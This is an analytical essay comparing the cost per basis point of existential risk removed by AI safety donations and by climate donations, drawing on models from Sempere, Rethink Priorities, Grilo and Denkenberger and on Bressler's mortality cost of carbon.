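The cost per basis point is the total cost divided by the total reduction in risk. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 1,700 people, $100,000 per person per year, 4.6 years and 14 basis points of risk removed. This gives a total cost of about $800 million, or roughly $57 million per basis point. Sempere instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a median of $26.7 million per basis point, with a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. His median differs from the $57 million estimate because it depends on the shape he gave each distribution.

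The mean price in the same model is about $94 billion per basis point. It is so high because of a few simulations in which the community achieved almost nothing, which made each basis point extremely expensive. The mean yield, which is what matters for a donor with a fixed budget, is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7 million per basis point. The same model with the same inputs therefore gives $7 million, $27 million or $94 billion, depending on what one averages.

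SoGive added a note questioning all four inputs. It suspected that the community might be smaller and more effective than Sempere assumed and careers much shorter, each of which would lower the cost, but that people might be more expensive, which would raise it. The range for the community's effect, 0.01% to 2%, matters most and has the least support. Sempere thought the effect wasn't completely insignificant but was definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable maximum.

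Sempere also calculated two limits that don't depend on what the field has achieved. For one, he assumed that everyone trying to reduce existential risk has $3 billion to $15 billion in total, and that the risk is 7% to 30%. Spending all the money to remove all the risk would cost about $5.4 million per basis point. He argues that a project that cheap should be funded immediately, because if every project were that cheap, the community could remove all the risk.

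For the upper limit, Sempere imagined a Manhattan Project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000, and cuts existential risk from 100% to zero. That costs around $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. Humanity couldn't afford to solve the problem by scaling up a project that costs more than this per basis point. Sempere admits that what civilisation can afford doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay. The limit is still useful for spotting projects whose supporters have convinced themselves to pay almost anything for a tiny chance of saving the world.

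### A billion-dollar project in Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities released a tool in 2023 for comparing global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. Users enter their own ranges for each input, and the tool simulates the results. One built-in example is a very large AI project. A reader discussing the tool summarised the project's default inputs as about a 0.6% absolute reduction in existential risk over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion.

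A reduction of 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the project costs $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Sempere gives $1.6 million to $4 million for the same inputs. His figures match the budgets divided by 5,000 basis points, which would be a reduction in existential risk of 50 percentage points. This looks like an arithmetic error, but it makes the project appear about 83 times as cost-effective as it is.

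The corrected price falls inside Zhang's range, but the agreement is weak evidence because Rethink Priorities told readers to put "very little trust" in the defaults. The team had planned to supply inputs based on the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't agree on them. One reader had noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects, although many people consider the extinction risk from natural disasters astronomically low. The project scored that well partly because the tool also counts disasters that kill many people without causing extinction.

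Another reader thought the defaults were too pessimistic, since $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success. The developers replied that they doubted that money could achieve much by itself. If aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) is very hard, it may not be solved in time however much is spent. If it is easy, someone will probably solve it without the donor. A donation changes the outcome only when the difficulty lies in between, and even then AI companies or governments still have to adopt the solution.

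### The microdooms model

A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asks how much existential risk one more AI safety career removes, in microdooms. It assumes diminishing returns: the tenth researcher adds more than the thousandth. If M is the ideal number of workers and R is the total risk they would remove, a formula with this property for the risk removed by n workers is

risk removed by n workers = R × ln(1 + n) ÷ ln(1 + M)

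where ln is the natural logarithm. With no workers the formula gives zero, and with M workers it gives R. To find the effect of one more worker when there are already N, we take the slope of this curve at N. For large N and M it is very nearly

risk removed by the next worker = R ÷ (N × ln M)

The post uses R = 20% and M = 100,000. Its other calculations assume 350 current workers, and with N = 350 the formula gives 0.2 ÷ (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms. The post reports 49 microdooms per career, which is about half a basis point.

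To estimate the cost, suppose a career lasts 20 years at $150,000 a year, the top of Sempere's pay range, for a total of $3 million. If each career removes half a basis point of risk, removing one basis point costs about $6 million. Computing, offices and management would add to this.

But 350 workers is too few for 2026. 80,000 Hours estimated that 100 to 800 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and Sempere noted that interest had risen since. His upper limit of 10,000 also includes researchers whose work is relevant but goes by another name. In the formula, the price rises in proportion to the number of workers and falls in proportion to R:

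| Current workers | Microdooms removed by one more, if R = 20% | Price per basis point, if R = 20% | Price per basis point, if R = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | $6 million | $60 million |
| 1,000 | 17 | $17 million | $170 million |
| 3,000 | 6 | $52 million | $520 million |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $170 million | $1.7 billion |

The ideal number of workers, M, has little effect on the price because the formula uses its logarithm. Raising M from 100,000 to 10 million increases the price by only 40%.

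The logarithm also gives odd results when there are few workers. It implies that the first worker removed 1.2 percentage points of existential risk, and that 350 workers have already removed about 10 points. Few people who have watched a new research field start would believe this. The early researchers may have done a lot, but one person working alone on a problem this size could easily have achieved nothing.

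The same post's linear model instead assumes that each added worker reduces risk by the same amount. If growing from 350 to 10,000 workers removes 10 percentage points of risk, each new worker removes about 10 microdooms. At $3 million per career, a basis point costs $29 million.

Its remaining version assumes that 10% of workers produce 90% of the impact. If 350 people are currently removing 10 percentage points of risk, the mean is 286 microdooms per person, while the median is only 31. The next dollar may well go to someone nearer the median, because donors don't fund people at random and the most promising researchers can usually find money somewhere. A donor who did fund at random should use the mean.

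Sempere's model has a related problem, because he compares the field's total cost with its total effect and so gets an average price. If returns are logarithmic from the first worker onwards, the average worker achieves ln N times as much as the next worker to join. For a field of 1,700 people, that factor is about 7.5, which would raise his median from $27 million to about $200 million per basis point. The true correction is probably smaller, since the logarithm exaggerates what the first few people did. Sempere also thinks that good training programmes, such as MATS, which selects promising researchers and pairs them with mentors, beat the field's average.

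A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* likewise guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective, but he expected tens or perhaps hundreds of billions to follow over the next few decades, with returns 10 to 100 times lower. If he is right, an accurate cost estimate for past work could still be badly out of date for a donor in 2026.

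### The figures side by side

| Source | Price per basis point | Meaning | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $165 billion | What it is worth | No, all existential risk |
| Sempere, 2021 answer | Over $70 billion | Break-even with global health | No, all existential risk |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Break-even with global health | No, biosecurity |
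| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Break-even with global health | No, all existential risk |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Funding bar | No, all existential risk |
| Sempere, upper limit | About $3 billion | Reject if dearer | No, all existential risk |
| Sempere, lower limit | About $5.4 million | Fund at once if cheaper | No, all existential risk |
| Sempere, AI safety field | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Purchase price, average | Yes |
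| Rethink Priorities, default inputs | $133 million to $333 million | Purchase price, illustrative | Yes |
| Microdooms model, 350 to 10,000 workers, R = 20% | $6 million to $170 million | Purchase price, next worker | Yes |
| Commenter on *Thresholds 1* | $1 million | Purchase price, a guess | Yes, slowing AI down |

Excluding figures that measure something else, the estimates for AI mostly range from a few million dollars to about $1 billion, which is still a several-hundredfold difference. About $100 million seems a reasonable central guess because the cheaper estimates mostly use averages or a very small workforce, but the sources would also support $20 million or $500 million.

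### How much risk is there to remove?

Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at about 10%, or 1,000 basis points, and Hilton estimates it at about 1%, or 100 basis points. These totals limit how much risk a project can remove. A project that removes a fixed share of the risk, such as one part in a thousand, is ten times as cost-effective on Ord's estimate as on Hilton's.

Estimates of total existential risk, of which AI accounts for only part, are no more settled. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the typical estimate of the chance of an existential disaster before 2100 at 10% to 20%, and cites an earlier survey that put the chance of extinction alone at 19%. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post reports much lower estimates from a forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%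 and subject experts gave it 6%.

Low estimates of AI risk make some of the models above look implausible. The microdooms post explicitly assumes a risk above 20%, so someone who accepts Hilton's 1% can't use its result without adjusting it. Removing 60 basis points, as in Rethink Priorities' example, would eliminate 6% of the risk on Ord's estimate but 60% on Hilton's, and few people expect one project to eliminate 60% of the risk at any budget.

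One way to avoid this is to start from the share of risk that more work would remove. In a discussion of a similar calculation about careers, a forum user suggested that each doubling of all AI safety work might remove 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. With 1,000 current workers, $3 million per career and a 10% risk, that gives $21 million to $42 million per basis point, or $210 million to $420 million if the risk is 1%. Nobody has measured the 5% to 10% figure either, but this method can't imply removing more risk than exists.

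Most inputs to these models date from 2020 to 2023, and developments since then push the price in both directions. People who now consider AI more dangerous should lower their estimate of the price if they think safety work can address the extra danger. A larger field raises the price, and so does having less time, at least for slow research, because a PhD student funded today might finish after the most important decisions have been made.

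The estimate also depends on the period over which risk is counted. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades and has no permanent effect. Someone who expects a short period of danger followed by safety could think the same project removes most of the risk humanity will ever face from AI. Two people can therefore agree about what a project does in the next 30 years and still disagree about how many basis points it removes over all time.

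### How much of the reduction did the money buy?

The models above also assume that the donor's money causes the reduction, which is easy to misjudge. If a donor pays a researcher who would otherwise have done the same work at an AI company or a university, the donation adds very little, even though the work may be excellent. In the discussion of Zhang's question, one reader said he would be at least twice as worried about AI if the community that studies existential risk had never existed. He also asked how much of that community's work would have happened without money from effective altruists, and how much of its effect came from founding new subfields in the past.

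The answers to his questions could raise or lower the estimated cost. If people would have done much of the work anyway, crediting donations with the whole reduction in risk understates the cost per basis point. If early grants started subfields that now attract other people's money, those grants were better than their direct results suggest, though new donations can't start the same subfields again.

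A shortage of good people would also limit what money can do. Zhang came to believe that the movement had much more human capital than money. On that view, funding is scarce and the next dollar should achieve a lot, and it is also reasonable to expect more money later. Others in the same discussion thought that people who could build and run new organisations were the scarce resource, in which case there would soon be little left for extra money to fund. The models don't account for this disagreement because they are built on the assumption that an extra salary produces an extra worker of typical quality.

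### Could AI safety spending do harm?

All the prices above assume that AI safety work lowers existential risk. Sempere isn't sure that it has. He writes that the rationality community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI risk, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Warning people that AI could become extremely powerful may have persuaded some of them to build it. His model includes only the positive part of the community's effect.

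Even a small harm could outweigh the benefit. At the geometric midpoint of Sempere's range, the community has removed 14 basis points of risk. If the existential risk from AI is now 10% and would have been 9.8% had the community not helped start those companies, that help added 20 basis points. The field as a whole would then have increased the risk, even if all its research papers were useful.

Critics on the forum have suggested other ways that safety work could do harm. A visible safety field can give governments and companies a false sense of security, especially if researchers avoid criticising potential employers. Researchers also have career reasons to publish insights that could help someone build more dangerous systems. Patching small failures might prevent minor disasters that would have frightened people into acting. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) support alignment work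 but describe four problems that could make it increase large-scale risks, and suggest a way to mitigate each. They advise governments and others trying to act in the public interest to target funding at alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

As the chance of harm grows, the cost of removing one basis point rises slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose a $27 million project removes one basis point if it goes well and adds one if it goes badly. With a 90% chance of going well, it removes 0.8 basis points on average, which works out to $34 million per basis point. The cost is $135 million at 60% and $1.35 billion at 51%, and it is undefined at 50% because the project removes no risk on average.

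Rethink Priorities' tool accounts for the chance that a project backfires. According to a forum user who went through the defaults for the large AI project, the project has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. If it has an effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is harmful, but the harm is only 30% as large as the benefit would have been. Subtracting the harm raises the cost by about 15% if the 0.6% reduction already excludes the bad outcomes, and by about 64% if it doesn't. The result is between $150 million and $550 million per basis point. Harm makes little difference because the defaults make it less likely than the benefit and much smaller. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, the project would be worth almost nothing, and a slightly higher chance of harm would make its expected effect negative.

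Sempere offers several replies to his own worry. He suggests that donors can choose work that seems robustly good, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), though he concedes that this doesn't stop safety work from drawing attention to AI's power. Donors can also accept some chance of harm if the expected effect is positive. His most convincing reply is that everyone now knows AI is likely to be powerful, so one more safety grant can hardly reveal it, even if the early warnings did damage.

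That reply is stronger about the past than about the future. A donor deciding where to give the next dollar can ignore the founding of OpenAI, because no grant can undo it. But alignment also has commercial value, as Guest and colleagues note, since customers want AI systems that do what they are told. Some of the research a donor funds could still help companies build and sell more capable systems sooner. This risk seems much smaller for work on testing or regulation than for work that makes models more useful.

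People who think speed is the main danger can fund attempts to slow AI down. The commenter on *Thresholds 1* who gave the $1 million figure meant this kind of work, which he considered badly neglected. He said the figure "could easily be" true but gave no calculation. If he is right, this work would be five times as cost-effective as the bargain Sempere would fund at once. A campaign to slow AI down can also go wrong, for instance if it restrains the more careful companies but not the others.

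## How do the two compare when tonnes are converted into existential risk?

A climate donation probably removes thousands of times less existential risk per dollar than an AI safety donation. Yet in the most explicit attempt at the conversion, *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022), Vasco Grilo found that this leading climate fund fell short of the funding bar for existential risk projects by a factor of only three. That gap is small almost entirely because of one input, the number of tonnes averted per dollar.

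### Grilo's conversion

Grilo used 1 basis point for the existential risk from climate change. This is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of Ord's 10 basis points and Halstead's 0.1. Including 80,000 Hours' guess of about 1 basis point doesn't change the mean.

For emissions, he used the Climate Action Tracker's estimates for 2020 to 2100 under current policies, which range from 3.3 to 4.1 trillion tonnes. His average was 3.76 trillion, or about 46 billion tonnes a year.

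The cost per tonne came from Johannes Ackva, the fund's manager, who privately gave Grilo a 95% range of $0.0001 to $10. Under that range, a dollar averts between 0.1 and 10,000 tonnes. Grilo described these numbers as informed guesses and said that Founders Pledge was working on more robust ones.

He gave each input a probability distribution, drew 10 million sets of random values, and got these results:

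| Quantity | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from climate change (basis points) | 0.146 | 0.815 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| Emissions, 2020 to 2100 (trillion tonnes) | 2.85 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.83 |
| Basis points per trillion tonnes | 0.0387 | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.691 |
| Tonnes averted per dollar | 0.252 | 31.6 | 2,340 | 3,970 |
| Basis points removed per $1 billion | 0.0000391 | 0.00626 | 0.640 | 0.953 |

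(Some copies of his table give the 5th percentile in the last row as 39.1, because the sign for millionths has dropped out.)

On these figures, each tonne emitted adds roughly a 1 in 37 quadrillion chance of existential catastrophe. Averting a trillion tonnes, more than 20 years of emissions, reduces existential risk by about a quarter of a basis point. At 2,340 tonnes averted per dollar, the fund reduces the risk by 0.64 basis points per $1 billion, so each basis point costs about $1.6 billion.

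Grilo compared this with six funding bars, five from replies to Linchuan Zhang's question and one from a private message. They ranged from 0.05 basis points of existential risk averted per $1 billion, based on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity estimate, to 10. The median was 2.17, which is 3.4 times what the fund achieves and equals about $460 million per basis point. To reach the median, the fund would have to avert 7,940 tonnes per dollar, or about 0.013 cents per tonne.

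He left out Khorton's and Sempere's answers because both seemed lower than the bars they would really apply. Including them would lower the median to 1 basis point per $1 billion and the gap to a factor of 1.6.

### A vaguer guess makes the fund look better

The size of the gap depends heavily on how uncertain Ackva was. Grilo gave the cost per tonne a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric midpoint of Ackva's range, about $0.03 per tonne or 31.6 tonnes per dollar. The mean number of tonnes per dollar is much higher:

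mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 95% range covers 3.92 standard deviations, and the top of Ackva's range is 100,000 times the bottom, so σ = ln(100,000) ÷ 3.92, or about 2.94. The mean is therefore about 75 times the median, or roughly 2,360 tonnes per dollar. Grilo's simulation gave 2,340.

A donor who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean. But this mean reflects Ackva's uncertainty as much as anything the fund does. The table below keeps his midpoint of $0.03 per tonne and changes only the width of the range:

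| 95% range for the cost per tonne | Mean tonnes per dollar | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $0.003 to $0.32 | 63 | $58 billion |
| $0.001 to $1 | 150 | $25 billion |
| $0.0003 to $3.20 | 500 | $7.3 billion |
| $0.0001 to $10 (Ackva) | 2,360 | $1.6 billion |
| $0.00003 to $32 | 15,700 | $230 million |

In the last row, the fund exceeds the median bar by a factor of two. If Ackva had made his range about three times wider at each end, the same method would have ranked the climate fund above the bar, even with no new evidence in the fund's favour.

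About 84% of the expected tonnes also come from outside Ackva's range, in the luckiest 2.5% of outcomes, where a tonne costs less than $0.0001. His range doesn't specify how far below $0.0001 the cost might go, so we rely on the shape of the lognormal curve for that. If we cut the curve off at both ends of his range, the mean falls to about 410 tonnes per dollar and the price rises to $9 billion per basis point.

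The mean also looks too high when compared with total emissions. By September 2026 the fund had granted $86 million, according to Founders Pledge. At 2,340 tonnes per dollar, those grants would avert about 200 billion tonnes in expectation, or 5% of the emissions Grilo projects to 2100. At 10,000 tonnes per dollar, about $4.2 million would offset a year of humanity's CO2 emissions. Such results are hard to believe as an average over a whole fund, though one campaign might get that lucky, for example by making a clean technology cheap decades early. Grilo himself thought 2,340 looked like an overestimate.

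His median result is far less favourable to the fund, at 0.00626 basis points per $1 billion, or about $160 billion per basis point. The fund has roughly a 93% chance of doing worse than its own mean and only about a 3% chance of reaching the median bar.

### Averaging Ord and Halstead

The distribution for climate risk, by contrast, is too narrow. Its 90% range, 0.146 to 2.48 basis points, excludes both of the estimates Grilo was combining.

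If a donor thinks Ord and Halstead are equally likely to be right, the expected risk is the arithmetic mean of 10 and 0.1 basis points. That is 5.05 basis points, about five times Grilo's figure. With no other change, the fund removes 3.2 basis points per $1 billion and clears the median bar. Adding 80,000 Hours' 1 basis point as a third equally likely estimate lowers the mean to 3.7, and the fund still just clears the bar.

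Grilo's choice of a geometric mean is defensible, because it keeps one high estimate from dominating the rest and because Ord's later comments suggest that his own figure should now be below 10. But another reasonable way of averaging the two numbers can erase a gap of three, so the case against climate donations on this scale has to rest on the cost per tonne.

### What does a tonne cost a donor?

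Climate funds usually aim for around $1 per tonne. Stein says Giving Green's modelling suggests that such opportunities exist, but he readily admits that the modelling is very uncertain. Several people told Rethink Priorities they were confident of finding projects at roughly $1 or less. Its researchers weren't sure how far those projects could grow, so they used a slightly cautious range of $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne.

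Cutting emissions directly costs much more. Grilo took averages from a 2018 survey by the economists Gillingham and Stock. Converted to dollars, these averages are about $3 per tonne for reforestation, $25 for wind subsidies, $100 for livestock policies and $500 for solar panel subsidies.

Forest projects that look cheap may cost more per tonne if the protection is temporary. Giving What We Can's *Is climate change the world's biggest problem?* (Halstead and Ackva, 2022) describes a five-year scheme in Guyana that cost $20 per tonne if the forest stayed protected permanently. If protection lasted only five years, the scheme in effect rented carbon storage for $4.50 per tonne a year, equivalent to about $90 per tonne for permanent storage.

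Donors pay less than these prices per tonne by influencing how others spend their money. Halstead and Ackva estimate that governments and companies spend 100 to 200 times as much on climate as philanthropists do. If each $1 of advocacy moved $100 of public money, a tonne priced at $100 would cost the donor $1.

Supporting new technology could do even better, because the whole world benefits when it gets cheaper. In one example, adding 40 gigawatts of solar power in 2010 would have cut its cost by about $1,301 per kilowatt, while the same addition in 2017 would have cut it by only $70. A donor who helped win subsidies early may have averted emissions at a very low cost per tonne, but donors who support solar now can't expect the same return.

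The lower end of Ackva's range, $0.0001 per tonne, would require far more leverage. Each $1 of advocacy would have to move $1 million of public money into projects that avert emissions at $100 per tonne.

Matthew Dahlhausen, who has criticised both funds at length, commented under Stein's post that the evidence for $1 to $2 per tonne is weak. He says the funds rely on poorly validated models, many of them unpublished, and accept much weaker evidence than GiveWell, a charity evaluator that focuses on global health. He thinks Giving Green is improving but Founders Pledge isn't.

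The history of one estimate supports some of his criticism. In 2018 Founders Pledge modelled the future work of the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that campaigns for clean energy innovation and has received money from the fund. The model's optimistic estimate was 31.4 tonnes per dollar. According to Grilo, Ackva later said that this analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions". Yet the optimistic estimate for this one charity became the midpoint of Ackva's range for the whole fund.

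It is reasonable to expect well-chosen advocacy to be 100 times as cost-effective as direct subsidies, because a small campaign can affect a very large budget. But the models depend on guesses about what a government would have done without the campaign, which nobody can observe. A cost of $1 per tonne is a fair working figure for a good fund, though it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

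### The comparison at $1 per tonne

At $1 per tonne and with Grilo's climate risk figure, $1 billion averts a billion tonnes and removes 0.000273 basis points of existential risk, so removing one basis point costs about $3.7 trillion. The cost is $370 billion with Ord's risk figure and $37 trillion with Halstead's. These costs are proportional to the cost per tonne, so Rethink Priorities' range of $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne gives $1.8 trillion to $13 trillion with Grilo's figure.

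For AI, Grilo cites two papers by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. Both papers estimate the effect of one more dollar of AI safety research after the field has already received $3 billion. In Grilo's units, the 90% range is 0.08 to 50 basis points per $1 billion in the 2021 paper and 0.2 to 100 in the 2022 paper. Strictly, both papers measure the increase in humanity's long-term potential, which Grilo treats as equivalent to a reduction in existential risk.

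| Donation | Main assumption | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, Grilo's mean | 2,340 tonnes per dollar | $1.6 billion |
| Climate, Ackva's range cut off at both ends | 410 tonnes per dollar | $9 billion |
| Climate, Grilo's median | 31.6 tonnes per dollar | $160 billion |
| Climate, Ord's risk | $1 per tonne, 10 basis points | $370 billion |
| Climate, Grilo's risk | $1 per tonne, 1 basis point | $3.7 trillion |
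| Climate, Halstead's risk | $1 per tonne, 0.1 basis points | $37 trillion |
| AI safety, Sempere | Average for the whole field | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| AI safety, microdooms model | 350 to 10,000 workers, R = 20% | $6 million to $170 million |
| AI safety, Rethink Priorities | Illustrative defaults | $133 million to $333 million |
| AI safety, Denkenberger 2021 | $3 billion margin | $20 million to $12.5 billion |
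| AI safety, Denkenberger 2022 | $3 billion margin | $10 million to $5 billion |

At a central price of $100 million for AI safety, an AI safety donation is about 37,000 times as cost-effective as a climate donation at $1 per tonne. With Ord's estimate of climate risk and an AI safety price of $1 billion, it is still 370 times as cost-effective.

That last comparison slightly understates AI safety's advantage, since it combines Ord's high estimate of climate risk with an AI price that suits someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than he does. Both risk estimates should come from the same person. If each doubling of AI safety work removes 5% to 10% of AI risk, the AI price is $21 million to $42 million for Ord and ten times that for Hilton. The climate price is also ten times as high for Hilton. AI safety is therefore roughly 9,000 to 18,000 times as cost-effective on either person's estimates,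 because both consider AI 100 times as dangerous as climate change. A donor's general level of alarm about catastrophes does not change this ratio.

The value of climate work can be capped without estimating the cost per tonne. If AI safety can remove a basis point of existential risk for $100 million and climate change adds 1 basis point in total, eliminating all the existential risk from climate change is worth as much as $100 million spent on AI safety. On Ord's figure of 10 basis points, it is worth $1 billion. Climate philanthropists spent around $5 billion to $10 billion in 2021 alone, according to Giving What We Can. A small climate project could still be very cost-effective, but climate philanthropy as a whole could match AI safety only if climate risk were much higher than Ord thinks or AI safety removed much less risk per dollar than assumed here.

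### Does the last tonne do more harm than the average one?

Grilo's risk per tonne is an average, and the next tonne may do more harm than the average one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ackva explained that harm rises faster than emissions, because people can adapt to small temperature changes but each further degree is harder to adapt to.

If risk rises with the k-th power of emissions, the last tonne adds k times as much risk as the average tonne. In the earlier example, k was 2. At $1 per tonne, reducing risk by one basis point costs $3.7 trillion if risk is proportional to emissions, $1.8 trillion if it rises with their square, and about $730 billion if it rises with their fifth power. Grilo assumed that Ackva's cost range already allowed for this effect, so Grilo's results need no further correction.

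Some of Grilo's other simplifications favour climate donations. He counts emissions only up to 2100, which makes each tonne look more dangerous because, as he points out, emissions will continue after that. He also attributes all the risk to emissions from 2020 onwards, though earlier emissions contribute to the same warming.

A threshold could matter more than a steep curve. Suppose emissions affect the risk only by triggering a disaster once their cumulative total passes some unknown threshold. Each tonne then has a small chance of being the one that triggers it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.5 and 4 trillion tonnes, and emissions are heading for 3.76 trillion, the next tonne carries about 14 times the average risk per tonne.

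The multiplier is large in this example because emissions end up only a little way into the danger zone. Emissions would have to end up about a billion tonnes into it to bring $3.7 trillion down to $1 billion. That is roughly nine days of CO2 at the 2024 rate, and nobody can forecast emissions that closely. Averting a tonne achieves nothing if the threshold is known to be far above where emissions are heading, or if the world has already passed it.

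The thresholds that worry scientists are not much like the one in the example. Current trends would not lead to the loss of ocean clouds. The Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that warms northern Europe, could also collapse, but Halstead and Ackva put the risk at close to zero today and around 1 in 20 at 4°C. Because it is uncertain where such a threshold lies, the estimated risk rises gradually, so the k-th power formula may not be a bad approximation.

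A climate fund can also try to avert tonnes in the futures where they matter most. Founders Pledge says it plans for worst-case scenarios and looks for solutions that would work if everything else went wrong. If all the existential risk lay in the hottest 5% of futures and the fund averted all its expected tonnes there, each tonne would be worth roughly 20 times as much as Grilo's average tonne. Few grants could be this well targeted, since a technology that gets cheaper will also cut emissions in milder futures.

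Even if we combine these assumptions, climate donations are comparable to AI safety donations only if the cost per tonne is also lower. Ord's risk estimate makes averting a tonne ten times as valuable, a cubic curve triples that, and perfect targeting multiplies it by another 20. Together, these lower the cost from $3.7 trillion to about $6 billion per basis point, which is in the upper part of Denkenberger's 2021 range but still 60 times the central guess for AI safety. If the fund also averted tonnes at $0.10 each, the cost would be about $600 million per basis point, which is within the range of most of the AI estimates. Someone who believes that the two are comparable has to accept something like all four assumptions, or think that AI safety work does very little.

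Denkenberger suggested in the comments on Grilo's analysis that an abrupt climate disaster might also set off a cascade that leads people to build AI with worse values. He thought this could raise the value of climate work considerably, but he did not estimate the size of the effect. It would count as indirect risk, and a large enough effect would push climate risk above Ord's 10 basis points.

### First dollars and last dollars

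Denkenberger also questioned the bar Grilo used. He thought most people who answered Zhang's question were saying what a project has to achieve to get money now, whereas Open Philanthropy's figure was for the last dollar it would ever spend, after funding everything better. He considered the last dollar the right comparison, which would make the bar much easier to reach.

He argued that a funder who will eventually pay for a project anyway should pay for it now if waiting would lose the benefit. Emissions may be an example, since a tonne emitted this year can't be prevented next year. But he admitted that climate is a complicated case, because most of its effects are about a century away. He thought the argument was stronger when applied to preparing for catastrophes that could happen within a few years, such as nuclear war.

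Grilo replied that money moves fairly freely between funders who care about the long-term future, so the last dollar each one spends should do about the same amount of good. He thought Open Philanthropy's figure was lower mainly because its staff had meant it to be conservative.

Whether the fund clears the bar on Grilo's mean result depends on which bar is used. It clears Open Philanthropy's bar of $20 billion per basis point by a factor of 13. With the median result it misses the same bar by a factor of eight, and at $1 per tonne it misses by a factor of about 180. A simpler calculation in the comments assumed that the fund averts 1,000 tonnes per dollar, a thousand times as many as at $1 per tonne. With a climate risk of 0.1 basis points and 4 trillion tonnes of emissions, the result was still only 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, half of what the bar requires.

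The last-dollar argument only lowers the standard that a climate project has to meet before a very rich funder should consider it. A donor with $1,000 who could give to either project would still reduce existential risk more by giving to the AI project.

### Founders Pledge's reply

Founders Pledge did not dispute the ranking. Ackva wrote that when people ask him where extra money or staff should go, he tends to nudge them away from climate and towards causes that focus on the long-term future. He raises money for a climate fund, so his agreement is stronger evidence than an AI researcher's would be. In a report for Giving What We Can, Halstead and Ackva reach the same conclusion by instead weighing how large, neglected and solvable each problem is. They think climate change is easier to make progress on than AI risk, partly because falling emissions are a clear sign of success, so they are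 unsure how cost-effective climate work is at the margin. They still consider AI safety and biosecurity more promising for a donor with no prior attachment to a cause.

He defends the fund by saying that its money comes mostly from people who want to give to climate. He says the team tries to spend that money as well as possible and takes care not to attract money that would otherwise go to higher priorities. Matt Lerner, the research director at Founders Pledge, added that many of its roughly 1,700 members are committed to particular causes and would not otherwise have given to effective charities. He said climate giving also introduces members to the organisation's way of thinking, which can later interest them in problems like AI risk. He also regards the grants themselves as a good way to improve the long-term future, though not the best.

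This is a good reason for the fund to exist. If a member would otherwise have paid for emission cuts at $100 per tonne, moving the money to a project at $1 per tonne averts 100 times as many emissions. If that member was never going to give to AI safety, the question of whether they should have doesn't arise.

But the argument holds only if very little of the money would otherwise have gone to AI safety. At $1 per tonne and $100 million per basis point of AI risk, a dollar to AI safety removes as much existential risk as about $37,000 to the fund. Donors had contributed $178 million by September 2026. If more than about $5,000 of that would otherwise have gone to AI safety, the fund has on balance increased existential risk. With Grilo's mean instead of $1 per tonne, the limit is about $11 million.

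The same ratio applies to members who arrive through climate and later give to AI safety. If the fund has caused an extra $5,000 to go to AI safety, that money has removed as much existential risk as all the climate donations combined. Lerner says that introducing members to other causes this way works, but he gives no figures in his reply for how much money has moved in either direction.

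## What changes if both are converted into lives or money?

If the common unit is lives, AI safety donations are still more cost-effective on central estimates, but by a factor of about 80 instead of tens of thousands. The gap narrows because this unit also counts the ordinary deaths that a climate donation prevents. It prevents roughly a thousand times as many of these as deaths from existential catastrophe.

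### How many tonnes cause one death?

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021) estimates that 10,000 extra tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 cause 2.26 deaths by 2100, or about one death per 4,400 tonnes. Bressler added a link between temperature and death rates to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and calculated how many more people die if the world emits one more tonne. The figure counts only the extra deaths from heat, minus the deaths from cold that warming prevents. It excludes deaths from famine, floods, infectious disease and war.

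The answer depends on how hot the world gets, because deaths rise faster than temperature. In Bressler's model, climate change causes around 100,000 deaths a year below 2°C of warming but more than 4 million at 4°C. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 5 deaths in the late 2040s and 40 in the late 2090s. His headline figure assumes 4.1°C by 2100. If the world holds warming to 2.4°C, it takes about 9,300 tonnes to cause a death. Halstead thought in 2022 that 2.7°C was the most likely outcome, so 9,300 tonnes is probably closer to the truth than the headline figure.

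A donor also needs to use the marginal number of deaths per tonne, which is far higher than the average. Bressler projects 83 million deaths by 2100 in the hotter scenario. If the world emitted 4 trillion tonnes by then, the average would be one death per 48,000 tonnes. The next tonne causes about ten times as many deaths as that average, partly because deaths rise more steeply as temperatures increase and partly because a tonne emitted early has more decades to cause harm.

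Even the sign is a little uncertain. Bressler's estimates range from minus 1.71 to 6.78 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, where a negative number means that the cold deaths avoided outnumber the heat deaths.

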